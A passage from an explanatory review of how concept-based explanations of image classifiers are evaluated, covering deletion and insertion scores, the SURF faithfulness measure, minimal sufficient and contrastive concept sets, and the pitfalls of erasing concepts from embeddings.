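| ImageNet, deletion | 0.902 | 0.939 | 0.808 | 0.545 |
| Retinal scans, insertion | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Retinal scans, deletion | 0.954 | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.455 |
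| Skin lesions, insertion | 0.980 | 0.790 | 0.940 | not reported |
| Skin lesions, deletion | 0.418 | 0.254 | 0.366 | not reported |

The repeated 0.980 is probably the highest score possible. If the first concept takes the accuracy from 0% to 100%, and straight lines connect the points of the curve, the curve averages 50% over the first step and 100% over the other 24, which gives 24.5 / 25 = 0.98. On the retinal scans, then, a single concept was enough to restore the prediction, whichever method had found it.

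The other scores can be converted to numbers of concepts in the same way. On ImageNet, the prediction changed after about three deletions with LAD, two with FACE and twelve with ICE. On the retinal scans, it changed after fewer than two with LAD and about four with FACE. On the skin lesions, it changed only after about 15 deletions with LAD, although inserting one concept was enough to restore it, so many of the 25 concepts must be able to replace each other. Akash and colleagues noticed that the skin lesion heat maps mostly mark the edge of the lesion and the skin around it, leaving the inside, which matters more for a diagnosis, unexplained.

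They also report that both scores improve with longer lists. The insertion score on ImageNet rises from 0.941 with 10 concepts to 0.992 with 100, but the highest possible score also rises, from 0.95 to 0.995. With either list length, it takes just over one concept to restore the prediction. The deletion score rises from 0.860 to 0.956, but the number of deletions needed grows from about two to about five.

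One concept may be enough because LAD fits each set of patterns to pictures of one class only. Adding almost any pattern from the guitar set to a blank representation could therefore make "electric guitar" the highest of the 1,000 scores. This would also explain why LAD's reconstructions keep nearly all of the original predictions. Even replacing every guitar picture's activations with the average for guitars would probably do well on that measure.

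### Does the language matter?

To find out what the phrases contribute, Akash and colleagues replaced the fixed CLIP maps with learned ones. The reconstructions still kept all the predictions, but the deletion score on ImageNet fell from 0.902 to 0.507, and the number of deletions rose from about three to thirteen. They conclude that the language determines which patterns the method finds.

The comparison shows that fixing the maps changes the patterns a lot. It doesn't show that the phrases have to be the right ones, because it didn't test maps for random words or for another class's phrases. The experiments with Roman law terms and random strings showed that a method can work well with words unrelated to the pictures. FACE also reaches a deletion score of 0.939 without any language, so a high score doesn't require meaningful names.

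Neither test could detect a wrong name. If someone swapped "maple neck" and "tuning pegs" after the fitting, the patterns, their order of removal and every score would stay the same. To test the names, one could ask people to mark the maple neck in new pictures, then compare their marks with the heat map. For the retinal scans, an eye doctor could do this with "drusen-like structures", the phrase LAD attaches to the yellow deposits typical of macular degeneration.

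A low score can also come from the test itself. In LAD's results with a vision transformer, the deletion score was only 0.02, but the classifier made its prediction from a part of the representation that the deletions did not change.

### Counting the errors for every class

In the CVPR 2026 paper *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja argue that deletion tests don't properly measure faithfulness. They object first that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly, since setting it to zero may leave some of it behind or remove part of another concept. They also object that the altered activations may be unlike those of any real picture, which can make a network behave unpredictably.

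The second objection is weaker for LAD on a ResNet, because only averaging and a linear layer come after the deleted activations, and a linear layer has no regions where it behaves unpredictably. But the class that scores highest when the representation is almost blank may still have little to do with how the classifier treats photographs.

Their alternative, SURF (surrogate faithfulness), tries to calculate the classifier's output from the explanation alone. For each class i, it computes

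ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ cᵢₖ

where cᵢₖ is how strongly concept k of that class is present in the picture and αᵢₖ is the importance that the explanation gives it. Kumar and Ahuja want this calculation to be simple, because a reader has to make the same connection between the concepts and the prediction. SURF then compares the results with the classifier's scores for all classes, not just the predicted one.

It reports the average error in the scores and an error in the probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the classifier's probabilities and those the explanation leads to. Suppose the classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.50 for electric guitar, 0.40 for banjo and 0.10 for everything else, while the explanation leads to 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Both favour the guitar, but the probability error is (0.40 + 0.35 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.40, because the explanation doesn't show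 that banjo was a close second. This matters to anyone who wants to know why the classifier chose one class over another.

Kumar and Ahuja checked SURF and two older measures on explanations whose quality they knew. The perfect explanation gives each class one concept, which is its own weight vector, with the vector's length as the importance. They then made the importances random, and finally the concepts as well. A good measure should give worse scores each time:

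| Explanation | ICE's measure: predictions kept | ConceptSHAP's measure: predictions kept | SURF: predictions kept | SURF: probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 0 |
| Random importances | 100% | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Everything random | 3.3% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

ICE's measure doesn't use the importances, so it can't detect that they are random. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a small network to reconstruct the embedding from the concepts, and this network does far better with random concepts than with perfect ones. Bottleneck models with a trained last layer have the same problem. Checking the predicted class is not enough, as the 97.5% in SURF's own row shows.

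The check is less useful for comparing SURF with deletion. Kumar and Ahuja never ran a deletion test on these three explanations, so they don't show that deletion would rank them wrongly. SURF's score for the perfect explanation is also expected, because the formula has the same form as the classifier's last layer, apart from a constant that Kumar and Ahuja add back.

The perfect explanation, which has the best possible SURF score, has only one concept for "electric guitar", the electric guitar weight vector. The obvious name for that concept is "electric guitar", which a class-name filter is designed to exclude. A class-neutral list will therefore usually be less faithful by this measure, and SURF could measure how much less.

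Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods on a ResNet-50 that sorts pictures into 101 classes, with five concepts per class. ICE kept 98.9% of the predictions but had a probability error of 0.628. CRAFT kept 90.6%, and its error of 0.878 was almost as high as the random explanation's. A sparse autoencoder did best, with an error of 0.195, but it doesn't do as well on every network. In the supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, its error is 0.226 on one other network and 0.567 on another.

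A scale difference common to all classes can't fully explain why methods like CRAFT score poorly on SURF, even if their importances were never meant as multipliers. Kumar and Ahuja also compared the order of the class scores, which doesn't change when all the scores grow by the same factor. The rank correlation with the classifier was still only 0.093 for ICE and 0.366 for the sparse autoencoder.

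Kumar and Ahuja suspect that most of the methods fail because they find each class's concepts using only pictures of that class. Concepts found in banjo pictures then give poor results for a picture of a guitar. They did not test LAD or FACE, which also work class by class.

On a ResNet, LAD could replace its percentages with a breakdown like the one Zhou and colleagues gave for the topiary garden, which lists each pattern's contribution to the class score and a remainder. ImageNet also has an acoustic guitar class, so comparing the breakdowns for the two guitars would show whether "maple neck" contributes more to the electric guitar's score than to the acoustic guitar's.

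### The smallest sets that matter

Deletion and insertion follow one fixed order of importance, so they can miss concepts that matter only in combination. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) instead search for two kinds of concept sets. Keeping a sufficient set and erasing all other concepts preserves the prediction, while erasing a contrastive set and keeping the rest changes it. Both kinds must be minimal, so no concept can be removed from a set without losing this property, though a different set may be smaller.

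Their concepts are 150 to 300 common words from picture captions, after a filter has removed words too similar to the classes. Except when CLIP itself is the classifier, they map the classifier's embedding into CLIP's space, erase words there and map the result back. Here are some of the most frequent sets, with the share of the examined pictures to which each applies. A minus sign marks a word whose similarity to the picture is negative:

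| Classifier and class | Sufficient set | Contrastive set |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, deer | hunting (74%) | hunting (58%) |
| ResNet-18, car | taxi (86%) | civic (88%) |
| VGG-19, cat | milk (57%) | agricultural − (35%) |
| ResNet-18, cropland from a satellite | plate (99%) | tennis (100%) |

A taxi is a kind of car and the Civic is a Honda, so the filter left close relatives of the class in the list. Milk probably isn't visible in most pictures of cats, but people often mention the two together. These sets look more like word associations than things a classifier detects.

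With one combination of search and erasure methods, Canizales and colleagues found an average of 548 sufficient and 1,602 contrastive sets for each picture of a car. The results are still readable because ten or fewer sets are usually enough to cover all the pictures of a class. But a reader who sees only "taxi" could easily think that the classifier needs it, even though hundreds of other sets would have preserved the same prediction.

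The word "sufficient" is also a little too strong. Checking sufficiency properly would mean trying every combination of the remaining words, so Canizales and colleagues assume that putting a word back never changes a prediction that is already right. When they put words back at random, the prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of trials, depending on the classifier and the pictures. The contrastive sets don't need this assumption.

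### What else an erasure removes

All these sets depend on erasing one concept without disturbing the others, which is difficult when concepts overlap. In a made-up example with two dimensions, "wheels" is (1, 0) and "road" is (0.6, 0.8). The class weight vectors are (0.8, 0.6) for "car" and (0, 1) for "ship". One can erase "wheels" from a picture's embedding by simply subtracting its direction, or by making the smallest change that also keeps the score for "road":

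| | Original | "Wheels" subtracted | "Wheels" erased, "road" kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1.25) |
| "Wheels" | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Road" | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Class score, car | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Class score, ship | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Simple subtraction also removes more than half of "road". The second method preserves "road", but only by increasing the other number in the embedding, which raises the score for "ship" from 0.5 to 1.25. The prediction changes to "ship" although the picture is no more like a ship than before.

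Canizales and colleagues introduce this second method. It protects every word on the list and nothing else, and the filter has removed the words closest to the classes, so the class direction is free to move. If CLIP is the classifier and all the class names are on the list, the method keeps every class score fixed unless it erases a class name, so erasing any other word could not change the prediction. "Hunting" can be a contrastive set for deer partly because "deer" is not on the list and so is not protected.

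Simple subtraction lowers the class score by the concept's strength in the picture times its similarity to the class weight vector, which is 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8 in the example. BEE uses the same kind of similarity for its ranking, so erasing a concept from an embedding is less independent of the similarity scores than it seems, and much weaker evidence than changing the picture.

Canizales and colleagues also tried LEACE, an existing method that learns from labelled pictures how to change the embeddings so that no linear classifier can detect the concept. LEACE has a different problem with shortcuts. If firefighters appear in every training picture of a fire truck and in no others, the two labels are identical, so erasing "firefighter" also erases everything a linear classifier could use to recognise the truck. This would change the prediction even if the classifier had never relied on the firefighters.

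Erasure can also be incomplete. Canizales and colleagues trained separate detectors on pictures with and without certain concepts. In pictures with wheels, erasing "wheels" lowered the detector's average score from 0.92 to 0.79, but erasing "ears", which were not in the pictures, also lowered it to 0.84. Some of this loss may come from mapping the embeddings to CLIP's space and back. In a test with "horns" on a ResNet-18, the mapping alone lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.65, erasing "wings" lowered it to 0.61, and erasing "horns" still left it at 0.42.

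Finally, they used an image generator to remove the concepts of some contrastive sets from the photographs themselves, for example the sea and the freight from pictures of ships. The classifiers still gave the original answer for 96% of the edited pictures, and the removed concepts were still present in the embeddings. The researchers conclude that the classifiers infer such concepts from context. Alternatively, the direction for "sea" may overlap with the one for "ship", so that any picture of a ship scores highly for "sea". Either way, we can't tell from a contrastive set found in the embedding what the classifier would answer if the sea were missing from the photograph.
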